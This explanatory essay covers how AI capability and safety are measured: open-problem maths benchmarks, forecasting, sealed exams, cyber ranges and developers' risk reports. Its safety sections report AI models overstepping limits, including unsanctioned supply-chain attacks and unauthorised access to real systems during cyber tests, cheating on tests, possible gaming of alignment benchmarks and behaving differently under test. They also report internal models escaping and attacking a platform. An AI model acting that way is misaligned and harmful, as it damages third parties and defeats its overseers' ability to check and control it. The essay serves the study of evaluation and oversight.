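No earlier benchmark score measured either result, but scores might still have predicted that something of the kind was coming.

Claude's scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and the Jacobian counterexample followed by July. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of that increase may reflect fashion or more honest acknowledgements, but scores and research use clearly rose together.

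The scores were less useful for predicting which system would produce which result. In May, Epoch AI still found Claude models relatively weak at mathematics, although the gap might have been narrowing. Someone who used that analysis to guess which company's model would find the Jacobian counterexample might well have picked the wrong company. Outsiders could hardly have used scores to make a prediction about the unit distance conjecture, because OpenAI's model was internal.

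A reader who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 would not have guessed that the model could do original mathematics. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, yet the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reasonably attributes much of the poor result to the official setup, which didn't preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

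After a discovery, it is also easy to find a score that fits it. Anyone making a real forecast would have to state in advance which results to expect at a given score, and count the failures as well. Companies announce the conjectures their models settle, but rarely the ones their models tried and failed to settle.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

The two conjectures were famous and open, so few people could doubt that a correct answer was new. Novelty is harder to establish in other fields. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

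CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. Outsiders can't check either statement, and the company trains some models on conversations from users who opt in.

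If Anthropic is right about the transcripts and the agents did most of the work, Claude was psychologically creative. If Mestre is right that the findings are the same and the Copenhagen team had its result first, the discovery was not historically creative, however Claude arrived at it. If people steered the search, they deserve part of the credit. A search of the published literature would not have found the Copenhagen work, so even a careful judge could have wrongly marked the discovery as new to everyone.

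## Tests that do not rely on an answer written in advance

Test designers don't need an answer key if they have some way to recognise a good answer. For a mathematical conjecture, this can be a program that checks proofs. For a forecast, it is the event itself, and for most other work it is somebody's judgement. In each case the designers still decide something in advance, and that decision limits what the test can measure.

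### Conjectures and a proof checker

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems besides the one about unit distances. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. AI systems had already solved some, but many of those were obscure and could be solved with familiar techniques, and nobody knew how many attempts had failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives every model the same 68 open conjectures and counts the failures too. Bloom picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

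An attempt at one conjecture works like this:

1. The model receives the conjecture as a statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.
2. It has one attempt, 72 hours and $300 of computing. It can't use the internet, but it has mathematical software and a copy of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier.
3. It submits a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its opposite.
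4. A program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the original statement, uses no extra assumptions and passes every check in Lean.

The last step is there partly to stop cheating. Without it, a model could redefine a term in the conjecture so that the statement became trivially true.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra also settled what is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, but that cost $405, so it didn't count. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two have this property, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 make each total from 0 to 15 in exactly one way. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction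 of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts Astra solved five conjectures, for over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Two of the five fell in only one attempt out of three, so luck affects a score based on single attempts. A lead of two to nothing is also thin evidence on its own. If two equally good models had two solutions between them, one particular model would have both about a quarter of the time. But Astra solved its two official conjectures in all ten attempts at them, which can hardly be luck. (Nobody gave the other models ten attempts.)

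Neither Bloom nor Epoch had to know whether a conjecture was true, and Comparator accepts any valid argument, however strange. This avoids most of the problems with narrow or mistaken answer keys. The choice of problems, their formal wording and the requirement for a formal proof are still fixed.

The choice of conjectures is openly personal. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom.

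The score depends partly on how the problems are worded. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof of any one of them would settle all three, so a single theorem could add 4.4 percentage points to a score, which is more than Astra's total of 2.9%.

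The rule requiring formal proofs can add a lot of work, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, which mathematicians often treat as settling the matter. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that it measures the ability to solve problems others have posed, not to find new ones, although Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems.

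A proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems solved at least in part, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. Of these 372, 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom checked the statements before the test, choosing among existing Lean versions for 50 of the conjectures and reviewing AI translations of the other 18.

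### How an open problem expires

FrontierMath Erdős needed no secrecy when it launched, because there were no answers to leak. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions, though later models will.

Epoch plans to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, then compare all models on the rest. This keeps memorised proofs out of the comparison but biases it towards newer models. If a model from 2027 was trained on all 17 solutions, the comparison would use the other 51 conjectures. Astra solved none of those, so the newer model could only tie or win. The remaining conjectures are also the ones that have gone unsolved through the most attempts, so scores from different years will not mean the same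 thing. A failure would still be informative, as Epoch notes, because a new model that can't solve a conjecture an older one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics.

### Objects that a program can check

Epoch's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has about 50 items and doesn't use Lean. The model has to produce something that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows match in exactly half their positions. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments.

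The problems are hard for people. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, reports that contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving one. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

This format avoids the work of formal proof, but it excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Also, a program can confirm that a grid works, but not that no such grid exists. The FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept, and a model can't be faulted for failing to solve those.

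Each problem has its own checking program, which can have the same faults as an answer key. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not recognise correct solutions. It removed another in September because the object might be too large to check, and it removed others that turned out not to be important enough. Some programs also accept strong numerical evidence in place of proof. OpenAI has bought access to the programs. This would be harmless if every program were perfect, because passing would then mean solving the problem, but a developer's system could try repeatedly against an imperfect program until it found a loophole.

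Deciding who deserves credit for a solution is harder than deciding whether it is correct. In August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. It marked another problem as solved by humans, even though they had also used AI, because they said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch has since added a "human + AI" label.

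The benchmark gives no percentage scores, and Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it. The benchmark is partly meant to detect when a model invents new theory instead of applying known techniques. Epoch AI says in the benchmark's overview, *About FrontierMath* (2026), that nobody can know in advance which problems require new theory, so people will have to read the solutions and decide.

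### Questions that nobody has answered

Few subjects have anything like Lean. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tried to test models on unsolved questions in general. They began with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only questions that were at least two years old and had attracted plenty of views and votes, had language models discard those that seemed vague or easy, and reviewed the remainder by hand. The final 500 are mostly about science and technology, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science fiction book. Real people wanted to know the answers, which isn't true of most exam questions. (Some questions are probably unanswered only because the right person never saw them.)

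Since no program can check the answers, a language model screens them first. It checks whether an answer addresses the question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, then judges whether the whole answer is correct. It runs each check three times and passes the answer only if every verdict is favourable. The best model's answers passed on 15% of the questions. At least one model passed on 144 questions. People then checked answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to ten. Many of the other answers cited references that don't exist.

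The yield is low mostly because few of the answers being screened are likely to be correct. Nie and colleagues also tried the screen on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known answers. Their figures imply that it passed about 34% of the correct answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of answers to unsolved questions are correct, then out of 1,000 answers the screen would pass 17 of the 50 correct ones and about 108 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 14% of those that passed would be right. That share would be lower for harder questions, because fewer of the answers would be correct to begin with.

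The models involved date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would surely answer and screen better. But UQ still depends on volunteers who know enough to check the answers that pass screening, so a correct answer on an obscure subject could go uncredited for a long time.

### Answers that do not exist yet

Nobody can leak next month's inflation figure. In a forecasting test, a system states the probability of some future event, and the evaluator waits to see what happens. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the system says *q*, the average penalty is

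$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so a system does best by reporting its actual estimate. The second term comes from chance, which is why these tests need many questions. Suppose the true probability is 50% on every question, and one system always forecasts 50% while another is always ten points off. The better system's average penalty is only 0.01 lower, but chance moves the difference by about 0.1 on any single question. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 400 independent questions. Real questions are rarely independent, because one election or war can decide dozens of them.

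Forecasting questions ask about events that have not happened yet, so a system cannot have memorised the answers and the designers do not need to know them. The designers still choose the questions and the rule for settling them, and they favour events with a clear result by a fixed date. "Will the central bank raise rates in March?" is therefore a better question than "Will this policy turn out to be a mistake?" Evaluators also have to wait for the results, and the developer may withdraw a model before its forecasts for next year can be checked. Evaluators can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but then the system may have read about the outcome.

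Rolling tests such as LiveBench keep replacing their questions but still have answer keys. They belong in this section only because the questions didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. Developers can still prepare for the format, and Cruz and Aji add that refreshing the questions doesn't standardise how each system runs the test.

### A sealed exam held once

Cruz and Aji's own proposal, from March 2026, is an "LLM Olympiad" on the model of the international contests for school pupils. Its organisers would keep even the types of task secret, so a developer couldn't know whether to prepare for reasoning puzzles or for extracting facts from documents. The exam would run in stages:

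1. The organisers publish a syllabus with the input and output formats, the limits on time and tools, and the scoring policy.
2. Anyone may propose tasks, but task authors can't enter a model in the same round without strict safeguards.
3. A small committee selects the tasks, encrypts them and publishes a hash of the file. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the string, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the tasks.
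4. Developers commit to a fixed version of their system before scoring begins.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same software. If they find a scoring bug, they disclose it, fix it and rerun everyone.
6. Afterwards they publish the scores, and then the tasks and the code.

Publishing everything lets outsiders catch a bad answer key within weeks, which they could not do with FrontierMath's private problems. But the exam still relies on answer keys or other scoring rules, and Cruz and Aji prefer rules that a program can apply. A good answer that nobody foresaw would still get a zero on the day of the exam.

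Cruz and Aji acknowledge the other limits. Nobody has run the Olympiad, and it would need trusted organisers and a supply of good tasks from people who get little in return. The organisers can run a downloadable model themselves, but they have to reach a closed one through its developer's servers, where it could change or use hidden tools without their knowledge. They could repeat some questions to catch changes, but Cruz and Aji would still report the two kinds of entry separately. An exam with only a handful of tasks may also favour systems that happen to suit the committee's taste.

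Mathematics has a similar exam. First Proof, a non-profit project, held its third round in October 2026 (First Proof, 2026). Mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems each had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that each system gets one attempt per question and that about 30 expert referees grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The organisers published the problems, human solutions, AI solutions and referees' reports within two weeks of the test.

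ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Ten problems are too few to conclude much from the difference in scores.

The referees also graded exposition and credit to earlier work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Comparator would have passed a correct proof even if its citations were inadequate.

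The fifth system, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were roughly four months behind the leading closed ones on general benchmarks. The referees judged this system generally weaker than the best model of December 2025, ten months earlier. One system's results on ten problems are limited evidence, but they suggest that much of the open models' gains on ordinary benchmarks had not carried over to research mathematics.

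Every problem in First Proof has a short human solution, so the exam can't show whether a system could solve a problem that people can't. The referees also have to repeat their work for every new system.

### People and models as judges

Chatbot Arena's users write the questions and judge the answers, so it covers requests no designer would have thought of. But Nie and colleagues note that users tend to submit common questions that are easy to put into words. Voters who can't check an answer also have little to go on except how convincing it sounds, so they can end up choosing a fluent wrong answer over a correct one that is badly written. Companies can still distort the ranking by testing many model variants privately and publishing only the best.

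Expert graders can check more. A lawyer, for example, can give credit for a clause that the test's designers never considered. In GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI describes a similar test, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects from freelancing websites. The designers still choose the tasks and the graders, though, and graders' tastes differ. In the study described earlier, reviewers who rated research ideas agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

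High agreement can be misleading too. In a test by Nie and colleagues, people and the AI screen judged the same 25 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their verdicts matched 92% of the time. But the screen passed three answers, and people accepted only one. Nearly all the agreement was on answers that were plainly wrong.

AI judges also favour models from the same developer. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers more than other models' answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another, and Claude overrated every model's answers. The ranking depended heavily on the judge, and models that one judge put first dropped several places under another. The more elaborate screen used for UQ removed most of this bias and reproduced the true ranking on questions with known answers. Nobody can check whether it also does this on unsolved questions, and Nie and colleagues advise against building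 leaderboards from AI verdicts alone.

Dynabench's contributors write questions while a model answers them, and look for ones that it gets wrong. Unlike a fixed test, this method can respond to what a system does, because a contributor can follow up a strange mistake with ten more questions like it. The contributor still has to know the right answer. The method also tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, for the same reason as the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam, and it is harder on the model that the contributors were trying to fool than on other models.

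### Watching systems at work

The remaining option is to give a system a job and observe the results. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Customers and suppliers can raise problems that no test designer would have included, and the agent can be judged without an answer key, by whether the café covers its costs. But it is a single café, and nobody can rerun last month with a different model to see whether any success was due to the location.

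In a controlled trial, researchers randomly decide which tasks people do with AI, then compare the time taken, the errors or the sales. Without random assignment, people would give the AI the tasks they expected it to do well, and it would look better than it is. The experiment in which 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas was one such trial, and it overturned the favourable ratings the AI's ideas had received before anyone carried them out.

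All six models fell short on Hong's informal test, which used tasks from Epoch's own work. This would have been hard to predict from Epoch's capability index, though the test reflected only one employer's work and standards.

Researchers still decide in advance what to measure. A trial that records only time saved will miss a drop in quality that shows up a year later. Trials are also slow and expensive, and the model has often been replaced by the time the results are ready.

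### Where the choice goes

| Method | Still fixed beforehand | Blind spot it removes or shrinks | Blind spot it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Problems, formal wording, proof as the goal | Answers the designers didn't know | Informal insight; finding good questions |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Problems, checking programs | Answers the designers didn't know | General proofs; proofs that no solution exists |
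| UQ | Questions, screening method | Questions that only an examiner would ask | Good answers that the screen rejects or nobody can check |
| Forecasting | Questions, settlement rule | Leaked answers | Anything slow or hard to settle |
| Rolling tests | Kinds of task, answer keys | Old questions in training data | Unforeseen good answers |
| LLM Olympiad | Rules, tasks, scoring | Preparation for a known format | Unforeseen good answers; small samples |
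| First Proof | Problems, grading criteria | Poor exposition and missing credit | Problems that people haven't solved |
| User votes | Voting format, ranking formula | Requests nobody planned for | Errors that voters can't spot |
| Expert grading | Tasks, choice of graders | Good answers outside the key | Graders' tastes and shared mistakes |
| Dynabench | Task format, target model | Failures found by following up mistakes | Failures that contributors can't recognise |
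| Trials and real use | Setting, outcome measured | Situations nobody wrote down | Outcomes nobody records |

As the second column shows, these methods move the designers' choice to another place but never remove it. Cruz and Aji admit that a small committee's selection of tasks could decide the Olympiad's ranking. Still, the choice can do much less damage in some places than in others.

It can help to replace a separate answer for each question with a single rule for all of them. Two of the five conjectures that Astra settled were false, though Erdős had expected both to be true. A key based on his expectations would have marked both correct disproofs wrong. Under the rule "prove it or disprove it", both counted as correct. Mathematicians have also tested the proof checker Lean far more thoroughly than anyone tests an ordinary answer key.

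Judging an answer after it is written also helps. A First Proof referee who meets an unfamiliar method can read it, argue with a colleague and give it full marks, whereas someone writing an answer key has to anticipate the method. Refereeing takes a great deal of expert time and introduces the referees' biases, but other experts can read their reports and disagree.

Making the choice of problems public is easier. Anyone can read Bloom's 68 conjectures and object that seven on Sidon sets is too many. With a sealed test, critics could not make that objection until someone released the questions.

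None of these methods helps much with issues nobody thinks to examine. For example, experts can recognise a good proof they did not expect, but only if someone has asked for a proof.

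## What a score can show about safety

Safety claims are mostly negative. A developer wants to be able to say, for example, that its system can't break into a company's network, or that it won't try. Tests are much better at supporting positive claims. A single break-in to a simulated network shows that a system can do it under the conditions of the test, while a failed attempt shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given.

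The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who ran one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who ran three would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. Even after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

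A score also depends on how much computing the agent may use on each attempt. Evaluators usually cap this, and AISI found that raising the caps changes the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument.

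Successes also need checking, since AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A reader can usually tell from the transcript whether a success was genuine, but can't tell from the transcript of a failure whether a better prompt would have worked.

Tests for harmful behaviour have the same limit. Tempting a model to lie can show that it lies in that situation, but if the model stays honest, the test shows only that it resisted the temptations somebody thought of.

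### The arithmetic of clean results

Suppose a system goes through 3,000 trials of a test for harmful behaviour and never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

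| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This is much tighter than the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 items. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it must also hold for systems that are right about half the time, whose scores vary the most by chance.

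A thousand failures in a million uses may be tolerable if each failure is a rude reply, but not if each one gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent. Some users also look for failures on purpose. Someone who tries 1,000 variations of a forbidden request, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The 0.1% limit also holds only if the trials are independent, the grader catches every failure, and the trials resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials are really 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, they may contain little more information than 30 trials, which would allow a failure rate of up to 9.5%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the trials resemble only 99% of use, the system could fail every time in the remaining 1%. Together with the 0.1% allowed in the rest, that would mean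 about 11,000 failures in a million uses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how rare a real failure can be. The company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to somebody's real systems. If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had about a 94% chance of containing none.

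In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is nearly 10,000 times the rate in Anthropic's search. The comparison is crude because the models and tasks differed and AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Even so, a clean record in Anthropic's search would have been a very poor guide to behaviour in AISI's tests.

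### Failures that nobody set out to provoke

To measure Mythos 5's hacking skill, AISI had it try to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. A score for finding flags doesn't record the model's other actions, which in this test included a supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software that others rely on).

AISI has since written a test for this behaviour. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The first warning of this behaviour was an accident with another company's model that affected real people. That accident led to the test, which evaluators can now use to check every new model.

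(Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret. In those tests the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions would have thought it was attacking practice targets.)

### When a test can no longer rule an ability out

Developers have often argued that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking in 2024. In outline, an argument of this kind has three steps:

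1. Any system that could carry out a dangerous attack could also pass a certain easier test.
2. This system fails the test.
3. Therefore it can't carry out the attack.

Once a system passes, the second step is false and the argument fails. Passing doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because the test was easier than the real task. But nobody can use that test again to rule out the ability in that system, even if its designers add more questions of the same difficulty. Saturation therefore removes a reason for thinking that systems are safe, as well as making them harder to rank.

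The Last Ones could be used this way only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it. The network was small and weakly defended. At the time, AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. A sceptic could still say that a properly secured network would have stopped the models.

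AISI spent five months building one. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find. This one had no deliberately planted way in, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. The results came out on 1 December 2026:

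| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate on this network above 78% at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for clean results.

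The conditions still favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network while they attacked it, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. The results don't show that either model could take over a company whose security staff are watching, but nobody can now cite Zero Energy as evidence that they couldn't.

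OpenAI had already reached a similar position before Astra's release, when it wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI considers its own results to support that rating. From then on, the case for releasing the model depended on whether the safeguards would hold, and a safeguard test that finds no failures can only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be.

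Something similar has happened with tests of whether AI can automate AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend across earlier models, some additional information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes on an open-ended research task. By September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, its own tests only complemented the information Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

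Testimony is a poor substitute for a test that a model clearly fails. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and finds that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

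### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, covers its models up to July. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer didn't intend, relies on more than test scores. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

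In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

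The review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Doubt about detection is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is worth very little if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that harmless models always pass. If the tests catch 95% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. If they catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to 8.2%. (These numbers are only for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones, which is much of the problem.)

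METR had raised this doubt before. In its first such review, of Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. It thought this was unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. In March, METR (2026) again questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had missed some misbehaviour.

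METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore holds only for a limited time. A model that is safe mainly because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and METR's hardest tasks already no longer provided an upper limit on what Anthropic's models can do.

### Alarms and comparisons

Fixed tests are still useful for safety, because a single genuine success on a test like Zero Energy is enough warning that something is wrong. After the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. It could give that advice without knowing how the models would fare against active defenders.

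Fixed tests also show how one model compares with another under the same conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at hacking, however those levels are defined.

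Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the Elite cyber challenges, but it is unclear how reassuring this is. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the designers' difficulty ratings don't match very well how hard the challenges are for the model, and the Elite challenges may be closer to being solved than their name suggests.

A score used as a warning also has to change early enough. On Zero Energy, one model succeeded in none of its runs and a later model succeeded in all of its completed runs, so the success rate gave no warning in between. Partial credit can reveal progress sooner. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and anyone following that average could have anticipated a full success.

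People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Evidence from outside the test

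Many researchers think a claim of safety needs more than scores. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. The same problem arises when people prepare for a known test format, but a model that has learned to look well behaved may be more dangerous than one that openly fails.

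Trials in real use and monitoring both avoid part of this problem. Monitoring collects evidence while a system is at work, so the evidence comes from the situations people care about, and it can provide far more of it than any test. Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

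But someone still has to decide what a monitor looks for. A scan for web addresses won't find a model that quietly does bad work on safety research. Monitoring also tends to catch a failure after it has happened, and the developer isn't always the first to notice. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July, and that OpenAI didn't reveal until days later that its own models were responsible.

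Researchers can also study a system's internals, for instance with the sparse autoencoders described earlier. If they could reliably recognise an intention to deceive in a model's internal activity, they wouldn't have to think of a situation that provokes a lie. Nobody can do this yet, and a method that works on known examples of deception may miss a kind no one has seen.

Developers hold most of this evidence. METR needed the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Outside readers of such a report have to trust both the company that chose what to share and the evaluator who interpreted it. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement, and wants the evidence itself to be public. A published benchmark score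 has the advantage that outsiders can at least try to reproduce it.
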